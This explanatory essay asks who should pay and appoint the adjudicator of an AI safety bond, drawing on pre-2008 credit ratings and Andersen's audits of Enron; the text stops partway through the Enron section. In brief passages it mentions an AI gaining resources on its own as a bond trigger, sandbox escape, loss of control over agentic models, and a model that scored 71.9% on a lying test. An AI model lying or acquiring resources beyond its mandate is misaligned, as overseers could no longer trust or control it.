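# Who pays the adjudicator of an AI safety bond: lessons from credit ratings, audits and captured regulators

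## What an adjudicator does for an AI safety bond

An AI safety bond is money or another asset that an AI developer puts up in advance and forfeits if it breaks a stated safety commitment. The adjudicator is the person or body that rules on whether a breach took place. The bond deters a breach only to the extent that the developer expects the adjudicator to find one, so it matters a great deal who pays, appoints and can dismiss the adjudicator. Credit rating agencies, company auditors, bank supervisors and arbitrators have all had to judge parties on whom their income or position depended. Their records provide much of the evidence on how an AI safety bond's adjudicator would behave.

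### A $500 million example

Suppose a developer promises to release its next model only with safeguards running. These might be a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons and a security system that protects the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from theft. The developer backs the promise with a $500 million deposit, which it gets back if it keeps the promise for the agreed period and loses entirely if it releases the model without the safeguards.

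A developer that kept the money in its own account could refuse to pay, so the money is usually held in escrow. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines escrow as an arrangement in which an independent third party holds assets on behalf of the contracting parties. The holder, typically a bank or trust company, makes no judgment of its own and pays out once it receives the adjudicator's ruling. The adjudicator reads the commitment, gathers evidence on what the developer released and when, hears the developer's side and decides whether the developer broke the commitment. The bond's terms must name the recipient of any forfeited money at the start. The recipient could be a public treasury, a compensation fund or the people the model harmed.

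A recipient that stands to gain $500 million from a finding of breach has as strong an interest in the outcome as the developer, so giving it control over the adjudicator would only reverse the bias. The choice of recipient may also matter in court. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) sets out the English test from the Supreme Court's 2015 judgment in Cavendish Square v Makdessi, under which a sum due on breach of contract is a penalty only if it is out of all proportion to any legitimate interest the innocent party has in the contract being performed. A developer that had lost before the adjudicator could argue that a privately agreed bond was a penalty, and a recipient with no real stake in the model's safety would struggle to rebut this.

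The size and return date of the escrow deposit also need care. *Demonstrating Restraint* examines escrow as backing for a US government commitment to restraint with powerful AI, and two of the problems it raises also apply to companies. If the deposit is returned on a fixed date, a company can wait until then and break its promise the next day. And if the company would gain far more than the deposit by breaking its promise, the deposit will hardly affect its decision. For a large developer, $500 million could be small compared with the revenue from reaching the market some months early.

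### The promises a bond would back

Developers' published safety frameworks already rely heavily on if-then commitments, which could supply the terms of a bond. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a developer committing to add stronger security, controls on deployment and real-time monitoring if a model can meaningfully help novices to create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

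A developer can rewrite its framework. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes in these documents, reports that Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause with one to "act promptly to reduce interim risk". A bond would have to apply to the text as it stood on the day of the deposit, because otherwise the developer could avoid a breach by changing the text.

Much of the existing wording would also be hard to rule on. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores 12 companies on whether they have a clear policy of halting development when safeguards fall short, and the best four reach only 50%. Under xAI's framework, the company "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if risks are "material and unjustifiable". Meta commits to stopping, but only where a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. Any adjudicator would need considerable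 discretion to apply these phrases, and self-interest can influence how it uses that discretion without anyone noticing.

Even a numerical threshold leaves room for dispute. xAI adopted a rule against deploying any model that lies more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that one week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. The article counters that the risk of losing control of a model is, if anything, greater when the model acts as an agent. If a bond had been in place, an adjudicator would have had to decide whether the threshold applied, and xAI would have had a strong interest in who that adjudicator was.

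At present these promises rest mainly on reputation. In September 2026 six US AI companies signed a White House accord, which *AISN #83* describes as a set of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, places the accord within a self-regulatory approach. The companies have since agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Developers that hire their own auditors choose and pay the people who judge them, so this conflict of interest already exists, even though AI safety bonds do not yet.

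### How far such bonds exist

No developer is publicly known to have posted a safety bond like the one in the example. There are a few proposals, and in the two that deal most directly with AI bonds, investors put up the money at risk instead of the developer. Both draw on catastrophe bonds, which insurers use to pass on the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors deposit money and earn high interest, but they lose some or all of the deposit if a defined disaster occurs. Artemis, a trade publication that tracks catastrophe bonds, reported that $22 billion of them had been issued in 2026 by late November and that $67.6 billion were outstanding.

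*AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026) proposes that each developer define in advance the bad outcome its bond covers and the exact threshold for it. Investors' principal is held in escrow. If the event occurs, some or all of the principal goes to compensate the victims. Otherwise, investors get it back with interest.

In Papyshev and colleagues' model, a developer can raise money more cheaply by making its AI system safer or disclosing more about it. Investors lose everything if the system's impact falls to or below a set negative threshold, and otherwise earn a return that must exceed what a riskless asset pays. The required return falls as the expected impact improves. It also falls as investors become more certain about the impact, provided that they expect it to be above the threshold. Most investors can't assess an AI system, so they would rely on auditors' risk ratings.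 Papyshev and colleagues propose independence rules for auditors paid by the issuer.

The AI catastrophe bonds in AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) follow the insurance model more closely. Investors fund a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to hold their money, and the developer pays them an annual coupon that works like an insurance premium. Part of the coupon would vary with a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent score of the developer's safety practices that the proposal likens to a credit rating. The proposal assumes an expected loss of 2% of the fund each year and adds four to six times that as compensation for uncertainty, giving a coupon of 10% to 14%. It estimates that five developers paying about $10 million a year each could initially support $350 million to $500 million of collateral in total. The upper figure equals the sum that one developer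 posts in the example.

The choice of trigger decides who does the adjudicating:

- A trigger tied to court-awarded damages leaves the ruling to judges. It is accurate and slow.
- A parametric trigger releases the money on a measurable event, such as an AI gaining access on its own to resources above a set amount. It is fast, but someone must decide beforehand which measurement reliably indicates a catastrophe.
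- An index trigger pays when AI-attributed losses across the whole industry pass a set level. That avoids arguments over which company was at fault and weakens each company's reason to be careful.

AI Frontiers also suggests a combination, in which a technical failure moves the funds into escrow and a court's finding of liability releases them.

When investors' money is at stake, a payout after a disaster covers claims that the developer might otherwise have to pay itself. The developer may therefore welcome a finding that the trigger was met, while investors fight it. The developer benefits from a lenient judge earlier, when an audit or index score sets its cost of capital. If the developer forfeits its own money instead, it benefits directly from a lenient ruling on the trigger.

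*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) sets out a third design, which is closer to the self-posted kind. A company that deploys an AI agent places a bond in escrow before the agent runs. It forfeits the bond for verified harm rather than for a broken promise, and the money goes to the harmed people who had opposed the agent's operation. In return, a company that keeps the agent within its authorised limits faces no liability beyond the bond. The design excludes catastrophic and irreversible harm, for which the authors think a market is inappropriate.

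In Chandra and colleagues' model, computer hardware can attest to facts such as which AI model ran, how much computing power it used and whether it stayed inside its sandbox (a sealed-off environment), but it cannot establish that the result was harmful. That takes an audit or a court-like process, which they call the model's "genuinely trusted component". The parties can challenge a finding of harm and appeal to a slower, more trusted body, but the accountability half of the mechanism still depends on someone's honest judgement. Likewise, for the $500 million bond, records could largely settle whether the filter was running on the day of release, but someone would have to judge whether it was good enough to count as the promised safeguard.

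None of this appears to have reached investors. Evans (2026), in *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time*, reported in September that no new catastrophe bonds for cyberattacks had been issued so far that year in the standard format for large institutional investors. AI risk appears in the article's headline as "a future factor".

### Ratings, audits and rulings

The proposals lean on raters and auditors, and most of the historical evidence concerns them too. A bond's adjudicator does a somewhat different job.

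A credit rating is a forecast of how likely a borrower is to repay, and the Catastrophic Risk Index would do something similar for a developer's safety. Because unlikely things do happen, one bad outcome seldom proves a forecast wrong, which partly protects a lenient rater from blame. An auditor examines a company's books, or its safety procedures, and gives an opinion on whether they meet a standard. The auditor can add reservations to that opinion, and can blame the client for hiding documents.

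A forfeiture ruling decides whether a particular past act broke a particular promise, and the developer loses money if it did. There is little middle ground, and the developer knows at once what the ruling has cost. An unfavourable rating or audit opinion can also hurt a company badly, but usually through the reactions of investors and lenders, whereas a ruling against the developer forfeits money from the $500 million bond directly. Evidence from ratings and audits therefore applies only partly to bonds, and a bond's adjudicator could well face heavier pressure in any single case.

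The adjudicator can make two kinds of error. A wrongful clearance is a ruling of no breach when there was one. The developer keeps its money, the unsafe model may stay in use, and other developers learn that they can ignore the bond. A wrongful forfeiture is a ruling of breach when there was none, which punishes a developer that kept its word and discourages others from posting bonds. Wrongful forfeitures are easier to detect, because a developer that wrongly loses $500 million has lawyers, internal records and a strong reason to appeal. After a wrongful clearance, the only people who know about the breach may work for the developer.

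### Funding, appointment and removal

Someone can influence an adjudicator without bribery through funding, appointment and removal. Funding covers who pays, how much, and whether the money arrives in advance or case by case. Appointment is the power to choose the adjudicator, either for one dispute or for a term. Removal includes both dismissal and failing to renew a contract. A developer that controls all three can choose the adjudicator most likely to clear it. Separating these powers reduces this influence but doesn't eliminate it. A developer that pays the fees but has no say over who receives them has much less influence than one that can take its business elsewhere.

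A small model shows how these levers act on an adjudicator who knows that a breach occurred and thinks only of money. Let *V* be the value of the future work that the payer controls, and *d* the fall in the adjudicator's chance of keeping that work after a finding of breach. An honest ruling then costs the adjudicator *d* × *V* on average. Let *p* be the chance that a wrongful clearance comes to light, and *L* the loss that the adjudicator then suffers through fines, lawsuits and departing clients. A wrongful clearance costs *p* × *L* on average. Self-interest favours clearance when

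*d* × *V* > *p* × *L*

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the developer controls $10 million of future work and that a finding of breach cuts the adjudicator's chance of keeping it from 90% to 50%, so *d* is 0.4. A wrongful clearance has a 10% chance of being discovered, which would cost the adjudicator $20 million. On average, the honest ruling costs the adjudicator $4 million and the wrongful clearance costs $2 million, so a purely self-interested adjudicator clears the developer.

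The two sides would be equal if the chance of exposure doubled to 20%, if the loss on exposure doubled to $40 million, or if either *V* or *d* halved. If the adjudicator serves a single fixed term, is paid in advance and has no prospect of further work from the developer, *d* falls to zero and even a small risk of exposure is enough to favour the honest ruling. Vague commitments weaken the incentive to rule honestly by reducing *p*, because hardly anyone can show afterwards that a clearance was wrong when the promise depends on words like "material and unjustifiable".

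The inequality does not include the size of the bond. Raising the bond from $500 million to $5 billion gives the developer ten times as much to gain from a clearance, but does not by itself increase what the adjudicator loses by granting one. A larger bond may make matters worse, because it gives the developer more reason to offer the adjudicator future work or threaten to withdraw it. In the example, the $10 million that sways the adjudicator is 2% of what the developer saves. By the same arithmetic, if the recipient of forfeited money controls the adjudicator's future work, the adjudicator's self-interest favours wrongful forfeiture.

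The model leaves out honesty. Many people would rule correctly even if they lost by it, and with these numbers an adjudicator who would give up more than $2 million to avoid a knowingly false ruling still finds the breach. The model also leaves out unconscious bias, which researchers have documented in auditors. An adjudicator who sincerely believes that the developer kept its promise sees no wrongful clearance to expose, and so gives little weight to *p* or *L*. Heavier penalties would do little to correct this error, but making the adjudicator less dependent on the developer could still reduce it.

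## Credit ratings paid for by issuers before 2008

Credit rating agencies provide the largest body of evidence on judges paid by the parties they judge. The agencies grade debts from AAA, the safest, down to C, or D for a debt already in default. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch dominate the business. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, they gave AAA grades to thousands of securities backed by home loans, and later downgraded most of them. Investigators obtained internal emails that give evidence of the pressure on the agencies, and economists could study the results of that pressure by comparing the grades with what borrowers later paid.

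### From investors to issuers

John Moody began selling ratings to investors in 1909, and investors kept paying for ratings for some sixty years. In the early 1970s the large agencies switched to a model known as issuer-pays, in which they charge the issuer, the company or government that borrows money by selling the bond. White (2010), in *Markets*, reviews four explanations for the change and concludes that the question remains unsettled. As fast photocopiers spread, the agencies may have feared that investors would copy a friend's rating manual instead of buying one. The Penn Central railroad's bankruptcy in 1970 made issuers keener to have someone vouch for them, though it should have made investors keener to pay as well. The agencies may also have realised late that regulation had made their approval indispensable to issuers. Or the change may have been partly an accident, since a business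 that sells information can charge either side of its market, as newspapers charge readers and advertisers.

Regulation also limited the issuers' options. US regulators had barred banks from holding low-rated bonds since the 1930s. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tied brokers' capital requirements to the ratings of "nationally recognized" agencies and immediately gave Moody's, S&P and Fitch that status. It admitted only four more firms over the next 25 years, and mergers had reduced the total to three by the end of 2000.

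The conflict of interest was plain from the start, but White argues that concern for reputation kept it in check for about thirty years. Thousands of companies and governments issued bonds, so none of them could hurt an agency much by leaving (*V* in the earlier inequality was small for any single payer). Ordinary bonds were also simple enough for outsiders to notice a flattering grade (*p* was high). Issuers complained more about harshness. In 1995 a Colorado school district sued Moody's, alleging that the agency had marked down its bonds to punish it for not buying a rating. The court dismissed the suit, but an agency that sells ratings does have an incentive to be harsh on issuers that don't buy them.

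### How a mortgage security got its rating

Mortgage securities removed both protections. To make one, an investment bank pools thousands of home loans and sells claims on the borrowers' payments in layers called tranches. The top tranche is paid first, and the bottom tranche absorbs the first losses when borrowers default. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) repeats the process with tranches instead of loans. For example, a bank might pool BBB tranches from a hundred mortgage securities and divide that pool into new tranches, some of them rated AAA. Historically, AAA investments had an expected loss of less than 0.05%, compared with about 1% for BBB.

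A memorandum among the exhibits to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2010) describes most of the rating process. With the previews that arrangers obtained from competing agencies, it ran roughly as follows:

1. The arranger, usually an investment bank, sent data on the loans to more than one agency.
2. An analyst at each agency fed the data, such as borrowers' credit scores and the size of each loan relative to the house, into the agency's model. The model estimated how many loans would fail and how much the pool would lose.
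3. From this the model derived the cushion, meaning how much loss protection the top tranches needed beneath them. Analysts and arrangers often negotiated over how particular features of the deal would affect the grades.
4. The arranger compared the preliminary views and hired the agency or agencies whose terms it preferred.
5. The analyst at the hired agency took a recommendation to a committee of colleagues, which voted on it. The agency then published the rating and monitored the security afterwards.

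The formal process usually took two to six weeks. An agency that gave a preview and lost the contest earned nothing for its work, according to the New York attorney general's office (quoted in Lucas, 2023, *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*).

A smaller cushion could save the arranger a lot of money. Suppose a pool holds $1 billion of loans. One agency wants a 20% cushion, which leaves $800 million to sell as AAA, and another accepts 15%, which leaves $850 million. If AAA buyers accept 5.5% interest and buyers of the riskier tranches want 8%, choosing the lenient agency saves 2.5% on $50 million, or $1.25 million a year. The agencies also advised arrangers on which loans and tranche sizes would earn which grades, so they helped design the securities they rated.

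Shopping among agencies can inflate ratings even if every agency is honest. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) model agencies whose estimates are right on average but contain errors. If the correct cushion against losses is 20% and three agencies estimate 17%, 20% and 23%, an arranger free to choose will publish the 17%. Investors who take that figure at face value will think the security is safer than it is. Honest estimates vary more for complex securities, so the arranger gains more by choosing among them. A developer that could consult several adjudicators privately before appointing one would have the same advantage, even if all of them were honest.

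### Pressure inside the agencies

A small number of investment banks arranged most mortgage securities, and each could threaten to take all its deals to a rival agency. S&P went from rating about 700 mortgage deals and 80 CDOs in 2002 to rating more than 1,600 mortgage deals and 340 CDOs in 2006, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Between 2002 and 2007, the three agencies' combined revenue rose from under $3 billion to over $6 billion a year.

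Managers at Moody's watched their market share closely. Eric Kolchinsky, a former Moody's managing director, told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations of an unspoken understanding that managers would lose their jobs if their market share fell. In a 2003 email, a senior executive praised a team for taking 96% of its market against a target of 95%, and seems not to have mentioned accuracy. In October 2007, when Moody's was downgrading CDOs daily, managers were asked by email whether a fall in market share to 94% was a reason for concern.

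In 2005 an S&P research director wrote that an improved version of the agency's model could have come out months earlier if staff had not had to "massage" the figures for subprime and Alt-A loans (which are riskier than prime but less risky than subprime) to protect S&P's market share. The same director later warned that bending the criteria to win deals put the whole firm at risk. In 2004 S&P lost a large deal from the Japanese bank Mizuho after asking for a cushion at least 10% bigger than Moody's wanted, and an employee urged colleagues to address the problem before the next deal. A UBS banker warned S&P in 2006 that a stricter model might force UBS to use only Moody's and Fitch for its CDOs.

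Banks could also influence which analysts rated their deals, because an analyst could be replaced after a bank complained. Richard Michalek, a Moody's analyst with a reputation for making too many comments on deal documents, testified that Credit Suisse First Boston and Merrill Lynch had asked for a different analyst on future deals. His superior at the time confirmed this. Yuri Yoshizawa, who ran the group that rated CDOs, acknowledged taking analysts off some banks' deals but said this was to protect the analysts from abuse. Yoshizawa could not recall ever barring an abusive banker instead.

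When an analyst waived a rule for one deal only, the bank would cite the waiver as a precedent on the next. A Moody's analyst complained that Credit Suisse was exploiting both light reviews and "the growing sense of 'precedent'". A developer could use the same tactic on an adjudicator who hears a series of its cases.

These pressures combined in one CDO, Vertical ABS CDO 2007-1. In spring 2007, S&P's analysts complained that the UBS banker in charge would not cooperate or model the cash flows by S&P's criteria. A senior director at S&P wrote that such deals were unlikely to perform. One tranche then failed the test for a BBB grade by a hundredth of a percentage point, although an analyst had tried many ways to make it pass. A day later the team found a modelling mistake that had made the test too strict, and the tranche passed. S&P gave three of the nine tranches AAA grades that April, and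 by January 2010 it rated all nine D. The mistake may have been genuine, but people searching for a way to pass a deal are more likely to find errors that make a test too strict than errors that make it too lenient, even if they are honest.

Investigators picked these emails from millions of pages, so the emails show that the pressure existed but not how often it changed a grade. The scale of the failure is clearer. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Moody's Faulted for Chasing Market Share* (2010) reports that Moody's gave its top grade to 9,029 mortgage securities in 2006 alone. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, found that 83% of that year's AAA mortgage securities were later downgraded. CDOs did worse than simpler securities. White cites International Monetary Fund figures showing that, by June 2009, S&P had downgraded 90% of the AAA CDO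 tranches issued between 2005 and 2007 and had put 80% below investment grade, the cut-off at BBB- that many investors must observe. For ordinary mortgage securities from the same years, the figures were 63% and 52%.

### What the studies measured

An honest rating agency that did not foresee the fall in house prices would also have had to downgrade many securities. To separate bias from error, economists have therefore compared ratings that differ in who paid for them or in how much business the agency had at stake.

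S&P's switch from charging investors to charging issuers is the closest thing to an experiment on whether the payer affects ratings. From 1971 until June 1974, Moody's charged issuers while S&P still charged investors. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' bond ratings and found that Moody's ratings were systematically higher. S&P then began charging issuers, and over the next three years its ratings essentially matched those of Moody's. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh (2013), in *Who Should Pay for Credit Ratings and How?*, treat this as evidence that the identity of the payer matters.

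Comparing S&P with Moody's helps to rule out a general change in the economy as the cause, since that should have moved both agencies' ratings. The comparison doesn't show which agency was right, and S&P may have been too severe before 1974. However, Jiang and colleagues also found that S&P's grades rose only where the conflict of interest was sharpest, on bonds with larger expected fees or weaker credit. This qualifies White's account of three quiet decades, since reputation may have prevented scandal while issuer payment still raised the grades.

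Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2012) later found similar evidence when they compared ratings from Moody's, which is paid by issuers, with those from Rapid Ratings, a small agency funded by subscribers. Moody's ratings were slower to reflect bad news. They were most generous for bonds near the bottom of investment grade, where a slightly lower grade would have stopped regulated investors from buying.

Griffin and Tang (2012) compared, for 916 CDOs, the size of the AAA tranche that a leading agency's main model supported with the size the agency approved. The agency frequently approved a larger tranche than the model supported, and the likely technical reasons explained little of the difference. CDOs that did poorly in the model received the largest upward adjustments, and those with larger adjustments were later downgraded more severely. This suggests that the analysts' adjustments were not based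 on good information that the model lacked. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's own default standard for AA.

The issuer's size also mattered. He, Qian and Strahan (2012) compared mortgage securities from large and small issuers with similar ratings. Among those sold between 2004 and 2006, investors demanded higher yields on the large issuers' securities, which later fell further in price. Investors apparently suspected that agencies rated big customers more leniently, but the extra yield did not cover the later losses. Agencies also had evidence that strictness could lose them business. White notes that Moody's lost market share in commercial mortgage securities in 2007 after it tightened its standards. That loss corresponds to *d* in the earlier model, the judge's reduced chance of further work after an honest ruling.

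The evidence suggests that competition between agencies did not improve ratings. Fitch had a very small share of the market until a merger in 1997, but by 2007 it rated about a quarter of the bonds in a typical industry. Becker and Milbourn (2011) compared industries in which Fitch had grown at different rates. Where it had gained more market share, ratings were higher overall and predicted defaults less well. This doesn't fit a simple explanation in which Fitch gave weak companies generous ratings, because the industries where Fitch was strongest would then have contained more weak companies and had lower ratings. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh suggest that the older agencies let quality slip as their profits came under threat.

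Shopping for a single lenient agency can't explain all the downgrades, either. CDO tranches with only one rating were more likely to be downgraded, as one would expect if arrangers had shopped for that rating, but more than 80% of tranches had ratings from two or three agencies.

An analyst's own job prospects can also bias ratings. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) studied analysts who left rating agencies to work for companies they had rated. Before they moved, these analysts rated their future employers more favourably than other agencies did. They did not inflate their ratings of the other companies they covered. One staff member's hope of a job with a company being judged can therefore compromise an adjudicator's independence, even if the organisation's own income is secure.

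### When reputation is enough

Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012) model when a rating agency inflates ratings despite the risk to its reputation. The agencies' standard defence was that this risk kept them honest. In the model, an agency receives a signal about a company's quality and can misreport it. Investors eventually discover a lie and the agency loses future business, but some investors trust ratings at first. The agency inflates a rating when it gains more from the current deal than it expects to lose from damage to its reputation. This is most likely in a boom, because more investors are trusting and fewer companies fail, so lies stay hidden for longer. A second agency can make matters worse by giving the issuer another chance of a good rating.

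In the model of Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), reputation keeps a rating agency honest only while a large enough share of its income comes from sources other than complex securities. Suppose an agency earns $100 million a year, $10 million of it from rating complex securities. Inflating those ratings protects $10 million and puts the full $100 million at risk. If complex securities grow to $70 million of the total, inflation protects seven times as much for the same risk. Once complex securities dominate in the model, an agency with a good enough reputation is certain to inflate, because it has credibility to use up. On this reasoning, an AI bond's adjudicator would be safer if it had a busy practice outside AI, provided that its other clients valued honesty.

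Sangiorgi and Spatt (2017) point out in *The Economics of Credit Rating Agencies* that an agency may want a reputation both for toughness among investors and for leniency among issuers. An arbitrator or auditor who hopes for repeat work has a similar problem. Sangiorgi and Spatt also find that fees paid in advance can resolve the conflict, but only under certain conditions.

Kashyap and Kovrijnykh study how hard a rating agency works rather than whether it reports honestly. In their model, a company seeks money for a project of unknown quality, and the agency learns more about the project by working harder. Nobody can observe the agency's effort, so the best contract pays it according to whether its rating matches the project's eventual result. The agency works less and makes more errors when the company orders the rating than when investors do. But investors order ratings too often, even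 when the information is not worth its cost. Either arrangement can therefore be better overall, depending on what people believed about the project beforehand.

In one extension of the model, competing agencies cut their fees and then put in less effort, which fits the Fitch evidence even if issuers don't shop for ratings. In another, an agency must rate the same project twice. The contract that gets the most effort into the first rating withholds payment if the second contradicts it, which makes the agency slow to admit a mistake. An adjudicator that rules on one developer year after year could likewise become reluctant to find a breach that it should have found earlier.

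### The case for the agencies

Much of the damage might have occurred no matter who paid for the ratings. Mortgage CDOs were new and opaque, with little history from which to estimate losses. The agencies failed far less badly on corporate bonds, which they had rated for decades under the same issuer-pays system. White also cites research that traces slow downgrades back to at least the 1930s, when investors still paid for ratings.

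Regulators also gave investors reasons to welcome inflated ratings. A US bank needed $1.60 of capital for every $100 of private mortgage securities rated AA or better, but $4 for lower-rated ones. A bank's bond manager could therefore prefer a risky security with a high rating, because it paid more interest and still satisfied the rules. In a 1995 speech to the SEC that Lucas quotes, the head of Moody's rating practice warned that regulators had changed what agencies were selling, from credibility with investors to "a license from a government". Such a licence is valuable to an issuer even if nobody trusts the rating. An AI safety bond could have the same problem if regulators or insurers automatically accepted the adjudicator's clearance.

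Charging investors has its own problems. Once a rating is known, investors who didn't pay can use it, which leaves too little money to produce it. Sangiorgi and Spatt add that an agency paid by investors gains from keeping its information out of market prices, whereas issuer-paid ratings are open to everyone. Demos, a US think tank, also describes large institutional investors trying to influence the agencies once ratings determined what they could buy and hold. A plan to have the public pay for an AI bond's adjudicator would face the same free-rider problem, because everyone benefits from an honest ruling whether or not they contribute.

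Lucas, who has worked as an analyst at Moody's and UBS, argues that ending issuer payment would not improve ratings. He bases this on a period when the incentive to inflate ratings had largely disappeared. Sales of new subprime mortgage securities fell from $509 billion in 2006 to $27 billion in the second half of 2007 and almost nothing afterwards. S&P had no new subprime fees to win and its reputation was suffering, so it had strong reason to correct its old ratings.

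S&P was slow to downgrade subprime bonds. In April 2008 UBS analysts predicted losses on 292 of 400 subprime bonds in a widely followed set of indices. S&P still rated 96 of those 292 investment grade, including 24 at AAA. In July UBS identified 257 bonds that it expected to lose everything, and all of them did. At the time, S&P rated 39 of them investment grade. Lucas concludes that S&P's analysts lacked the skill to judge credit because they had worked for decades in a business that didn't reward it.

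The evidence shows that removing an incentive does not immediately produce good judgement, but it is weaker support for the claim that payment makes no difference. S&P had issued the original ratings and may have been reluctant to admit how wrong they were, as Kashyap and Kovrijnykh's model predicts. Lucas finds it implausible that banks would have punished S&P by withholding other business, since they too had given up on subprime, but does not address this reluctance. Lucas also blames issuer payment for the loss of skill in the first place, which implies that a different payer decades earlier might have left S&P with better analysts. The lesson for a new adjudicator is that secure funding needs to come with some test of competence.

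### Changing who chooses the rater

The first reforms tried to encourage honest ratings while still letting arrangers choose the agency. In 2008 Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, got the three agencies to agree to charge for preliminary reviews, so that a strict agency would earn something even if it wasn't hired. Lucas reports that the plan failed because arrangers stopped asking strict agencies for reviews. In 2010 the SEC required arrangers to share their data with agencies they had not hired, hoping those agencies would publish critical ratings without being asked. Few or none did, because nobody paid them to.

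Senator Al Franken of Minnesota proposed an amendment to the 2010 Dodd-Frank financial reform bill under which a board overseen by the SEC would have assigned an agency to produce the initial rating of each new structured security, instead of letting the issuer choose. The issuer would still have paid, but could no longer have rewarded a lenient agency with its next deal. By Sangiorgi and Spatt's count, almost two-thirds of the 99 senators who voted supported the amendment. House and Senate negotiators then replaced the plan with an instruction to the SEC to study it. The SEC published its study in 2012 and did not adopt the system.

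Lucas objects that an agency with guaranteed work and a fixed fee would cut costs instead of improving its analysis. This objection is serious for pure random assignment, but much weaker if the board gives more work to agencies with better records, or if someone checks a sample of the results, as regulators did in the Gujarat audit experiment discussed later. Lucas would instead cap an agency's income from issuers at what it earns by selling research to investors. Lynch (2009), in *Deeply and Persistently Conflicted*, prefers public funding, either for a government rating agency or to hire private ones. Coffee (2010) doubts that piecemeal rules can remove the conflict, and presents a subscriber-pays system as one of the basic alternatives.

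In 2006 Congress made it easier for new agencies to gain official recognition, and by 2023 ten agencies had it. But Lucas cites a *Wall Street Journal* analysis of 30,000 ratings, which found that in most types of structured security the newer firms tended to grade the same bonds higher than the big three did. Dodd-Frank also required federal agencies to remove references to ratings from their rules, which reduced the value of the "license". In 2015 S&P paid $1.5 billion to settle a federal lawsuit over its pre-crisis ratings, at least eight years after it had issued them.

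### Private ratings and current oversight

Issuers still pay for ratings, and part of the market has become less public. A private letter rating goes only to the issuer, the investors in the deal and their regulators, so outsiders cannot compare it with other ratings or with the borrower's later record. US life insurers hold many loans and bonds with such ratings, partly because a higher grade lets them hold less capital. In the earlier model, this secrecy lowers *p*, the chance that anyone exposes a lenient judgment.

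In 2025, staff at the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which US state insurance regulators coordinate, found that private ratings were higher on average than their own assessments of the same securities. The gap was larger for small agencies than for large ones. The association later took the analysis down for revision, and the sample may overstate the gap because insurers have most reason to seek a private rating when they expect a better grade. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, also warned in October 2025 that commercial incentives could lead smaller agencies to inflate their assessments of private loans.

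The SEC inspects registered agencies every year, but the 2006 law forbids it from regulating the substance of their ratings or methods. Under a procedure planned to start in January 2026, however, the insurance regulators' staff can challenge a rating that an insurer relies on if it differs from their own view by three or more notches (one notch is a single step on the scale, such as from A to A-). The insurer can argue its case, and if it loses, the regulators can disregard the rating when they set its capital requirement, although issuers still choose and pay the agency.

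## Arthur Andersen's dependence on Enron

Companies pay the auditors who examine their accounts, much as they pay the agencies that rate them. Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, audited the energy company Enron until Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Andersen approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt and inflated its profits, even though it had been in business since 1913 and had thousands of other clients, so any single client should have had little influence over it.

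### What Andersen earned and what it knew

Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, or $1 million a week. About $25 million of this was for auditing and about $27 million for consulting, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002). Andersen also did internal auditing for Enron, so it helped run some of the checks it later relied on as outside auditor. Enron called this "an integrated audit", and most of its directors saw it as an advantage.

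Andersen also advised on deals that it then audited. Enron sold assets to the LJM partnerships, which its own chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, managed. Enron bought the assets back in five of seven sales, sometimes within months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron*. A committee of Enron's board investigated the deals and found that Enron had overstated its earnings by almost $1 billion in about a year (Powers, 2002, *Report of the Special Investigation*).

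Some of the deals involved entities called Raptors, which were supposed to pay Enron if its investments fell in value. But the Raptors' ability to pay depended largely on the value of Enron's own shares, so they could fail just when Enron needed them. Andersen billed about $1.3 million for work on the Raptors. It billed $5.7 million for advice on LJM and another entity, Chewco, on top of its regular audit fees.

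Andersen's staff knew that Enron's accounting was risky. In February 1999 David Duncan, who led the Enron team, showed Enron's audit committee a chart that rated several practices as high risk. He wrote on a private copy that Andersen was "on board with all of these, but many push limits". In its internal reviews for 1999 and 2000, Andersen put Enron in its "Maximum" risk category.

Andersen gave some warning, but it recommended no change, and the committee asked for none. Robert Jaedicke, who chaired the committee, testified that when directors asked the auditors how they felt about the transactions, "the usual expression was one of comfort". When a senator asked him whether any auditor had ever admitted to being too close to management, Jaedicke said no, and added that such auditors "would not last very long".

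### The partners' meeting and the removal of Carl Bass

On February 5, 2001, fourteen senior Andersen partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. An email written the next day records that they discussed Fastow's conflict of interest, the amounts Enron kept off its balance sheet, and Enron's dependence on deals to meet its targets. The email describes part of Enron's earnings as "intelligent gambling". The partners decided to keep Enron on the grounds that Andersen had the right people and processes to manage the risk.

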